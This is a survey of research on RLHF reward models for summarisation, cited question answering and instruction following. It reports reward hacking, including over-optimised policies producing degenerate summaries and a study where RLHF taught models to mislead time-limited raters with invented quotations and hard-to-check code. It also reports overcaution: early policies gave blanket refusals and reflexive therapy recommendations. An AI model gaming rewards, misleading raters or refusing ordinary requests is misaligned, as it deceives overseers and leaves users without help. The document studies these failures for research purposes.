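Correcting for summary length lowered the 6.7B policy's win rate against human-written summaries by about five points, to 65%. Length explained about a third of the policy's lead over the supervised model.

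The reward model was more biased towards longer summaries than people were. The researchers had raters improve existing summaries with small edits, then compared the 6.7B reward model's scores with the preferences of a second group of people. When the edit made the summary longer, the reward model scored the edited version higher 89% of the time, and people preferred it equally often. When the edit made the summary shorter, people still preferred it 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only about 65% of the time. A policy trained on this reward could therefore increase its score by adding unnecessary words.

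Later researchers have tried to remove length bias from reward models for all kinds of text. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a correction applied during reward-model training. The researchers ranked 50 answers to each prompt, and the stronger the correction, the higher the shorter answers ranked. This shows that the correction works as intended, but not how strong it should be. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often prefer longer summaries because they contain more detail, so a reward with no correlation to length may be wrong too. A fixed length limit avoids part of the problem for summaries, although it led Stiennon's policies to write summaries close to the limit.

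### Optimising too far

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could trust their reward model. Using an earlier 1.3B version, they trained policies with progressively weaker KL penalties. The policy moved 3.8 nats with β at 0.10, 9.4 at 0.07 and 19 at 0.05, and the most extreme policy moved about 250. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

The reward model's scores also predict how often raters will prefer a policy's summaries to human-written ones. Human-written summaries score 0 on average, so raters should prefer the summaries of a policy that scores 2 about 88% of the time. Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. As optimisation increased, the predicted preference kept rising, but the raters' actual preference levelled off and then fell. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

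The most heavily optimised policy began its summary of a post about wanting to learn gymnastics with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". In its summary of a post about a broken fridge, the landlord "stubbornly postponees". Nearly all the samples followed the same pattern: a stubborn person, a row of question marks and a misspelt plea for help. They still conveyed roughly what each post was about.

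The final reward models had some weaknesses that may be related. The 1.3B version preferred a summary with "What should I do?" added to the end about two-thirds of the time, even for posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. Many of the training posts did ask for advice, so the question was probably a sign of a good summary there. The 6.7B version mostly got this right, but it preferred a post's title written twice in a row to the title alone 42% of the time. Both versions were good at detecting some important errors, such as swapping two people's roles. The 6.7B version preferred the original summary to the swapped one 97% of the time.

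ROUGE was easier to over-optimise than the reward models. The researchers tested this using best-of-n sampling with up to 2,048 summaries of each post. As the number of summaries grew, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level under ROUGE than under any of the reward models.

ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. The table shows how often different judges agreed with a rater about which of two summaries by the same 6.7B model was better:

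| Summaries from | Another rater | 6.7B reward model | ROUGE | Choosing the longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised model | 71% | 70% | 57% | 57% |
| Human feedback model | 60% | 62% | 50% | 56% |

All the figures fell, because the better model's summaries were harder to tell apart. The reward model still agreed with raters about as often as they agreed with one another, but ROUGE did no better than chance, and worse than simply choosing the longer summary.

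### Books

A Reddit post takes a minute or two to read, but OpenAI's raters needed more than 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) avoided this by breaking the task into pieces.

A program first divides the book into passages of about 600 tokens, which gives around 200 passages for a typical book. The model summarises each passage, using its summaries of earlier passages as context. It then summarises these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeats the process until a single summary covers the whole book, usually after three rounds. The same model writes the summaries at every stage. The researchers used versions of GPT-3 with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, which could read only 2,048 tokens at a time.

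Wu and colleagues showed raters one step at a time. Raters took about two and a half minutes to read a passage, then four minutes to write a summary or a minute and a half to compare two. To reduce length bias, the researchers asked them to judge how good each summary was for its length, and found that length then had little effect on ratings.

They also tested whether collecting comparisons improved a model more than collecting additional written summaries, which Stiennon's group could not afford to do. On single passages, a 6B model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 written summaries. With 10,000 of each, it clearly beat a model trained on 20,000 written summaries. Comparisons were also three times as fast to collect. Written summaries were therefore worth collecting at first, but beyond a certain point it was better to pay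 people to compare summaries.

To test the whole system, the researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model could not have seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote a summary and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and just over 15% got a 5. Human-written summaries sometimes got the same scores, but they scored much higher on average.

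Many of the summaries read like lists of events. The model confused characters, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that Obama was president. Some mistakes came from seeing only a small part of the book. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance, and the model, seeing only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. The summaries may also leave out details that seem trivial at first but matter later, such as a clue in a mystery or the many small moments through which a romance develops.

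Raters couldn't correct such mistakes at later steps, because they judged each summary against the text the model had been given, not the book. Rating this way was quick, but a summary could pass every check and still be wrong about the book. For example, if a lower-level summary wrongly reported a proposal, a higher-level summary that repeated it would count as accurate. Whole-book summaries got lower ratings than the summaries at any individual step, as one would expect if errors accumulate.

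Models trained only on the opening passages and the first summary that combined them did about as well on whole books as models trained on every level. The last 175B model trained on every level was worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues never found out why and could not rule out a bug. One likely difficulty is that raters agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were confusing, so their judgements were least reliable where errors had already built up.

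### Rewarding faithfulness in 2025 and 2026

Newer models can read a long text without dividing it up, but the summary is still difficult to check. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for finding false statements in summaries of novels, uses extracts of up to about 100,000 tokens. Checking a statement can mean comparing events in chapters that are far apart.

Models still make errors even when summarising short texts. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that GPT-4 judged 79–87% of the content of long summaries by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to be faithful to the source. For book-length texts, *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) reports that the much larger Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.47 out of 1 for faithfulness and 0.37 for recall, the share of key facts included. Models trained to reason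 at length were more faithful but left out more. Rewarding faithfulness alone could also lead a policy to leave out more, since a summary with very little information is unlikely to be wrong.

Much recent work on summarisation replaces human raters with automatic rewards. *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026) trains a summariser of long documents with GRPO and four rewards that a program can calculate. Half of the weight is on including the right keywords, because leaving out key information was the most common failure in early tests. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) rewards summaries for sharing topics with their sources and for having a suitable length. These rewards are easy to calculate and consistent, but like ROUGE they could give a high score to a summary that mentions the right things and gets the relationship between them wrong.

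Other papers use models to judge meaning. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) has a language model rate summaries for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, using almost the same instructions that Stiennon's group gave people. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) scores pairs of summaries with several metrics of factual accuracy and trains only on pairs that all the metrics rank the same way. This filters out errors peculiar to one metric, but not errors that the metrics share. Training remained stable for every model tested.

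Another approach is to filter the policy's output without changing the policy. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) scores individual sentences for factual accuracy and uses the scores to decide which ones to include within a length limit. This can remove a false sentence, but it cannot add a fact that is missing from every candidate sentence.

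Many summaries now have no human reader. An AI agent working on a long task can run out of room for its history, so it writes a summary and continues from that. *CompactionRL* (2026) trains the agent's summaries and its other actions on the same reward, which depends on whether the task succeeds. Changing only the model that wrote the summaries greatly affected success on programming tasks. *AutoCompact* (2026) does the same for a coding agent. Its only reward is whether the final code passes its tests, and it uses no KL penalty.

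Success is easy to check but says little about any one summary. An agent may write an excellent summary and then fail because of an unrelated mistake. *RECAP* (2026) therefore adds a separate signal for the effect of each summary. *SUMONE* (2026) instead tests how much information a summary preserves. It hides blocks of the agent's history and has a second model reconstruct them with the help of the summary. A language model then judges how much of each block was recovered (recall) and how much of the reconstruction was correct (precision). The reward is

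reward = average of (recall + precision) − λ × summary length / maximum length

The last term penalises length because the agent could otherwise score well by copying out most of its history. If λ is 0.5, a summary that takes up a fifth of the maximum length and scores 1.2 for reconstruction gets 1.1 overall, while one that takes up four-fifths and scores 1.4 gets 1.0.

A summary can also be useful without being true. *MaxIM* (2026) points out that a policy rewarded only for helping to predict an outcome can invent plausible details that tend to go with it. For example, if the goal is to predict which customers will cancel a subscription, adding a complaint about the price to the summary of a phone call could improve the prediction even if the customer never mentioned the price.

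*MaxIM* therefore also rewards mutual information between the summary and the text it is based on, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. Stock phrases that would fit any call add nothing to this reward. But mutual information doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a policy that always swapped two people's names would preserve as much information as one that got them right. When the agent updates its summary, the text it works from includes the previous summary, so mistakes can carry over, as they did with books.

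## Question answering with sources

A rater can check a summary against the original text, but often has nothing to check the answer to an open question against, and may simply choose the answer that sounds more convincing. Researching every claim would be slow, and raters might reach different conclusions. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind therefore trained systems to give evidence for their answers. Raters could then judge whether the evidence supported the answer, which is easier than judging whether the answer is true.

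### WebGPT

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step the model reads the question, part of the current page and a summary of its past actions. It replies with a command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The quoted passages become its references. When it stops browsing, it writes an answer using only the question and those references. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers removed Reddit and Quora from the search results so that the model couldn't copy answers from them.

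GPT-3 could not use the browser's commands without training, so people first used the browser to answer about 6,000 questions, and the model learned to imitate them. Raters then made about 21,500 comparisons between answers, about 16,000 of which were used to train the reward model. Each demonstration took about 15 minutes and each comparison about 10, so the data took roughly 5,000 hours to produce.

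The comparisons were slow because raters had to rate how trustworthy each reference was, then mark how well each claim in the answer was supported and whether it was relevant. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or it was common knowledge. Raters did not have to do their own research. When choosing the better answer, they gave most weight to avoiding unsupported information, followed by answering the core question, adding other helpful information, being coherent and leaving out irrelevant material.

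Training used only the final choice. Training the reward model to predict some of the more detailed judgements as well did not make it much more accurate. The checklist still gave raters a shared procedure, and they agreed with one another 73% of the time, about as often as researchers had agreed about Reddit summaries.

The best system used best-of-64 with the largest model (175 billion parameters). Raters preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, counting ties as half. Imitation alone would not normally achieve this, so the comparisons probably helped. Raters also preferred its answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For that test, the researchers removed the references, hired new raters and gave them only brief instructions. Nakano and colleagues consider this result less meaningful, because people put little effort into some Reddit answers and raters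 struggle to check facts without references.

### Why best-of-n beat reinforcement learning

Raters preferred best-of-64 answers to single answers from the imitation model 68% of the time. For a policy trained with PPO against the same kind of reward model, the figure was 58%. Combining the two methods was hardly better than best-of-64 alone.

Best-of-64 uses far more computing per answer, but the extra attempts are especially useful when the model browses. In a single attempt, the model has to choose a search and a link before it has the results. With 64 attempts, the system can visit many more pages and choose an answer after all the results have been collected.

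The reward model was probably also more reliable for best-of-n. Most of its training comparisons came from imitation models and best-of-n, so few included answers like those that reinforcement learning produces. The PPO policy ended up about 12 nats from its starting point, whereas best-of-64 can move at most 3.2. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning. It makes a policy's answers less varied, which may explain why applying best-of-64 afterwards helped so little.

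Tuning the imitation model alone closed much of the gap the researchers had first seen between imitation and reinforcement learning. A poorly tuned baseline would have made the reward model look more useful than it was.

### GopherCite

When an answer cites a whole page, the reader still has to find the relevant passage. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher to follow each answer with one exact quotation. They called the system GopherCite. While the model writes the quotation, a program allows only text that appears in the source, so the model cannot invent a quotation, though it can choose a misleading one.

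GopherCite sends the user's question to Google unchanged, whereas WebGPT learned to search. The researchers gave Gopher a few examples in its prompt, had it write tens of thousands of answers with quotations, and fine-tuned it on about 5,000 that raters approved, so they didn't have to pay for demonstrations.

Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They then chose between two answers. The reward model learned from 33,242 such pairs. Like the raters, it was given only the quotation, not the full page. The table shows how often raters found answers both plausible and supported. The short factual questions come from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches.

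| Method | Short factual questions | ELI5 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised model, one answer | 50% | 36% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 61% | 46% |
| Supervised model, best of 64 | 80% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 | 75% | 67% |
| Dataset's own answer and evidence | 84% | – |

Best-of-n again made the largest difference. It also selected among sources, because the system based each attempt on a different search result in turn. But on ELI5 questions, reinforcement learning helped even when combined with best-of-n, unlike in WebGPT. This may be because the reinforcement learning used more ELI5 questions than short ones. The evaluation had only 115 short questions and 121 from ELI5, so the margins of error are six to eight points.

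Raters preferred the ELI5 answers to top Reddit answers only 43% of the time. Menick and colleagues kept only Reddit answers that included a link, which are better than average, so this result doesn't show that WebGPT was better.

### Declining to answer

GopherCite can also reply "I don't know" when its best answer has a reward below a fixed threshold. With a higher threshold, it answers fewer questions but gets a larger share of them right. When the system attempted 70% of the questions, over 90% of its answers to short questions and over 80% of its answers to ELI5 questions were plausible and supported.

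Taking those figures as exactly 90% and 80%, and rounding the others, 1,000 questions of each kind would turn out as follows:

| Questions | Attempted | Good answers | Bad answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short factual | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Short factual | 700 | 630 | 70 |
| ELI5 | 1,000 | 670 | 330 |
| ELI5 | 700 | 560 | 140 |

On the short questions, declining 300 avoids 130 bad answers but loses 170 good ones. If a good answer is worth 1 point, a bad one costs c points and "I don't know" scores 0, declining pays off when

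130c > 170

so a bad answer has to do at least 1.3 times as much harm as a good one does good. On ELI5 questions, declining avoids 190 bad answers and loses 110 good ones, so it pays off once c exceeds 0.6. The right threshold therefore depends on the use. Someone settling a pub quiz may want a guess every time, while a patient asking about a drug dose probably doesn't.

A single threshold works only if scores on different questions are comparable, which training on comparisons doesn't ensure. GopherCite's reward model had also learned to predict whether each answer was plausible and supported, which may have put its scores on a common scale. The threshold worked better than using the probability that the answering model gave to its answer.

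### Supported but false

Both groups tested their systems on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time, outperforming GPT-3. It still sometimes relied on poor sources. For example, when asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish will make it happen, it answered that wishes can come true "by the power of thought".

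GopherCite did much worse. Raters found 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% true and informative, which was about the same percentage as for Gopher without any of this training. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

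Part of the problem is the requirement for a quotation. Few pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a true answer may have nothing to quote. Other true claims need more than one quotation. Showing that no US president was ever an AI researcher, for example, would require listing every president's occupation. GopherCite also treated every source as trustworthy, whereas WebGPT's raters had judged the reliability of references. This may explain some of the difference on TruthfulQA, although the systems also started from different models.

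A genuine quotation can still mislead, for example if it comes from one study that several others failed to replicate. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training gives a model an incentive to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if they misrepresent the overall evidence. They saw an early sign of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. Both groups suggest training a second model to look for evidence against the answer.

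### Wrong answers that convince raters

Evidence also helps less when raters have little time to read it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training with so little time for rating would improve the answers or only make them more persuasive, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about stories of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a separate experiment, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

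The researchers trained the question-answering model with PPO against two reward models, a general one trained on users' comparisons of chatbots and a specialised one trained on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly write simple tests. Raters did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

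| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Questions, specialised | +6.0 points | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

Accuracy barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that with the general reward model, accuracy fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4 points. With the specialised reward model, raters did worse than chance.

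Before training, arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory or relied on irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent and included invented quotations that looked convincing. Incorrect programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the raters' own tests. One program passed all four of a rater's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's. When the researchers instead trained on the correct answers, accuracy rose and wrong outputs misled raters far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

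The main dispute is over how flawed the reward was. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the original code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). They found that the policy received only about the first 480 tokens of each story during training. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of these shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, so they had no way to identify a correct answer. When Fluri, Chandna and Carroll ran the original code, the trained policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

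Fluri and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, gave both models the full story, and switched to a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story accounted for most of the improvement. They did not repeat the study with human raters or retrain on the other two tasks. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming experiment were also cut short, a milder form of the same fault.

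A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's group. The group said that many developers shorten texts in training, and that it had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to represent people without time to check a long source. But a person with three minutes can still look up a quotation, which this reward model could not do. The experiment is good evidence that a policy will learn to persuade when neither it nor its judge can see the facts, but weak evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training, where at least the policy can usually read the source.

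GopherCite's reward model also worked without the full source, but a program had already guaranteed that the quotations were real, whereas the model in Wen's experiment could invent its own.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating. In a product recommendation test, the model also made more unverified claims and more statements that were true but misleading.

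### Rewarding correctness and citations

Search is now a standard feature of chat assistants, and research agents read dozens of pages to write a report. Many developers train these systems by reinforcement learning on questions with short, known answers, which a program can check. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains that the most common reward has been F1, which measures word overlap. F1 combines precision, the share of the agent's words that are in the known answer, with recall, the share of the known answer's words that the agent gave. WALAR's word alignment score for translations uses the same formula. Like BLEU, F1 can score a wrong answer above a correct one. If the known answer is "12 March 1947", the wrong answer "13 March 1947" scores 0.67, while the correct answer "It happened on the morning of 12 March 1947" scores only 0.50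 because most of its words are extra. Training worked much better when the reward came from a language model that judged whether the answer was correct, even when that model was considerably weaker than the one used for the final evaluation.

When only the final answer is rewarded, an agent that guesses correctly or invents a step along the way gets the same reward as one that did the research. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) therefore adds a checklist of the facts that each answer depends on. The agent gets a higher reward if it identifies these facts, cites sources that support them and connects them to its answer.

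Long reports have no single correct answer, so developers reward their citations directly. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes such a reward for an openly documented research agent. A language model splits the report into claims and scores each one for recall:

- A claim with a citation scores 1 if the cited text fully supports it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't.
- A claim without a citation scores 1 if it doesn't need one and 0 if it does.

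For example, a report might contain one fully supported claim, one partly supported claim, one remark that needs no source and one statistic without a citation. Its average recall would be (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0) / 4, or about 0.63. The reward combines recall with precision, which penalises irrelevant citations, and with a check that every citation refers to something the agent retrieved. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives its judge similar instructions. The judge counts a snippet as relevant if it supports some of a statement's key points, so precision alone would not penalise a citation that supports only half a sentence.

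These rewards measure whether a claim matches its source, so, like GopherCite, they do not detect false or one-sided sources. An agent could also score high on recall by filling its report with remarks that need no citation, unless another part of the reward measures how useful the report is.

Language models that judge citations make mistakes too. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight models on whether a source supported a claim. Their F1 scores, which measure how well a judge picks out the supported claims, ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, a difference that could be due to chance. The benchmark was deliberately difficult, with only 18% of its claims supported, so judges should do better on ordinary reports.

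### How accurate citations are now

Modern systems rarely cite missing or irrelevant pages, but the pages they cite often don't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with web search. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the cited pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did best.

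More searching made this worse. The researchers varied how many times two models could use their tools, and measured the share of claims that the cited page supported:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. Their method may exaggerate the problem, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any in which the model draws its own conclusions. It also counts a claim as unsupported if the judge is unsure.

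A cited source should suit the question as well as support the claim. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), Seo, Jeong and colleagues examined 761,495 citations by ten models answering questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They found that 31% of citations distorted the source and 27% used an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Models that did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other. GPT-5 used unsuitable sources in 8% of its citations but distorted the source in 42%, while Claude Haiku used unsuitable sources in 30% and distorted the source in 12%. Models from the same company showed similar patterns of error, which Seo and colleagues attribute largely to the company's search system. If they are right, training a model to write better answers will not fix its choice of sources.

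Other evaluations give much better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) gave models a fixed set of search results and found unfaithful citations in only 1.0% of answers from a small GPT-5.6 model and 1.8% of answers from GLM-5.3-Flash. Most of its prompts asked for an answer in a set format, which leaves less room for error than a long report.

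The figures also depend on whether an evaluation counts individual statements or whole answers. If each of the ten statements in an answer independently has a 95% chance of being supported, the answer has about a 60% chance of being fully supported. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which 50–90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported.

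Most models can now easily produce exact quotations, as GopherCite was designed to do, but these still don't guarantee that a claim is supported. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 medical questions and told them to back each claim with a quotation from clinical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 gave an exact quotation for 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of them. GPT-5.4's quotations fully supported 76% of its claims. Most of the other quotations supported part of the claim. When the researchers searched the same sections of the guidelines for better quotations, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85%. The text Opus 5 had read therefore supported most of its claims, but it had quoted too little for a reader to confirm them.

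## Instruction following

Each reward model in the previous sections scored one kind of output, so researchers could tell raters what made a good summary or a well-supported answer. For a chat assistant, one reward model has to score replies to many kinds of request, such as writing a story about a bear, listing course titles from a table or explaining some code. Developers cannot write separate instructions for every task, so raters need a general standard that also covers requests the developers did not anticipate.

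### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method from OpenAI's summarisation project to whatever customers typed into the company's online Playground. They called the resulting versions of GPT-3 InstructGPT. In the data for the reward model, about 46% of requests were for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions, 11% were for ideas and only 4% were for a summary.

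Raters had to work out what the customer wanted and skip requests that were too unclear. For the final evaluation, OpenAI asked them to prefer outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and usually to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. But except on sensitive subjects, such as medical or legal advice, they could prefer a much more helpful output if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless. In borderline cases, they were to pick the output they would rather get from a customer assistant.

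When collecting the training data, however, OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness first, so the reward model learned a somewhat different standard from the one used in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues knew this, but putting harmlessness first would have meant deciding which requests the model should refuse, and they left that for later.

OpenAI hired about 40 raters through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. A screening test measured how often candidates agreed with researchers about which texts were sensitive and which outputs were better. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive requests and named the cultural groups and topics for which they could recognise offensive speech.

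The project used three sets of prompts:

| Training stage | Prompts by raters | Prompts by customers | What raters added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Raters wrote most of the first set because few GPT-3 customers were writing instructions yet. The 11,295 examples are less varied than their number suggests, because researchers turned some instructions into several examples each.

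A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 comparisons, and each output appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model trained on the same outputs repeatedly and overfitted in a single pass. They therefore kept all the comparisons for a prompt together and averaged their losses. This also reduced computation, because the reward model had to score each output only once. All the policies used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, because training one with 175 billion was sometimes unstable.

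PPO made the models better at following instructions but worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax". To limit them, they mixed in some of GPT-3's original training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The policy then maximised

average of R(x, y) + γ × average of log π(ordinary text)

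where R is the reward after the KL penalty, averaged over replies to customers' prompts. The penalty's strength β was 0.02 and γ was 27.8. The added term reduced the losses on every test, though the model still lagged behind GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Raising β instead never fully recovered the reading scores and made the reward much lower. One likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to replies to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect skills those prompts rarely use.

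Raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3B InstructGPT model to those of the 175B GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters. They preferred the 175B InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples that helped it follow instructions. Training the largest InstructGPT model with PPO took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of existing language tasks written as instructions. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Such collections mostly contain tasks with answers a program can check, such as classification, but more than half of customers' requests were for writing or ideas.

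InstructGPT was also more truthful. On tasks such as summarisation, where the output should use only the information supplied, it made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The gain on TruthfulQA is less clear. According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the results section calls the improvement small, and the 1.3B model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

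InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, about as many when the prompt didn't specify a tone, and far more when it asked for toxic text. Training had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. It did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias.

OpenAI tested whether the models had merely learned the preferences of their 40 original raters by hiring new raters who had supplied no training data and taken no screening test. The new raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. In another experiment, the researchers split the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the group left out of training 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups included in it. The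 new raters came from the same two companies as the original raters, so these results are weak evidence about the wider public.

InstructGPT still made some mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave the answer that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because the training data contained too few questions with false assumptions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model output that nobody could accurately predict the result. OpenAI had told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the reward model may have learned to reward hedging in general. InstructGPT also did poorly on requests with several conditions, such as a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

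### Helpfulness and harmlessness

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, which later released the Claude assistants, addressed the question of harmful requests that OpenAI had put off. They let raters decide what counted as helpful or harmful instead of writing detailed instructions, and hoped that a large and varied dataset would make up for less careful checking.

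Raters chatted with a model and saw two replies at every turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any text-based task and chose the better reply, which then became part of the conversation. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* reply. The first round produced about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

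The goals of helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Helping someone plan a robbery is harmful, and refusing to give someone a recipe is harmless but unhelpful. A reward model trained only on data for one goal scored far below the 50% expected from guessing when tested on the other, so it had learned something close to the opposite of what the other raters wanted.

Training on both helpfulness and harmlessness data largely solved this problem for reward models, especially large ones, perhaps because the large models were better at distinguishing harmful requests from ordinary ones. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest model but only 1.5% in their largest, which had 52 billion parameters.

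Policies were harder to balance. Early ones gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. "I can't answer that" is nearly always harmless, and is much easier for a policy to learn than being useful. Anthropic's data collection made this worse, because raters had steered each conversation towards the more harmful reply. The reward model was therefore trained on few examples of a very good response to a harmful request, such as explaining the problem and trying to talk the person out of it. The researchers partly fixed the policies by training on a larger share of ordinary requests. They recommended that others ask raters to choose the best reply rather than the more harmful one.

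Bai and colleagues also shortened the time between rounds of feedback. For about five weeks, they retrained the reward model and policy roughly once a week and gave each new policy to raters. This supplied comparisons between good replies, which the earlier data mostly lacked. To test the benefit, they trained one policy on 44,000 comparisons from the first round and another on the same number drawn equally from early, intermediate and weekly data. Raters clearly preferred the second policy. Its training data contained better replies, but the raters who compared them had probably improved as well, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

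The best replies were also harder to judge. The final reward model predicted raters' choices 74% of the time on the first round of data but only 67% on the weekly data. Raters were not expected to check facts, and they often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic saw almost no alignment tax in its larger models, even without mixing ordinary text into the training. RLHF made small models worse on standard tests, but it improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters on most of these tests. The two groups used largely different tests, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

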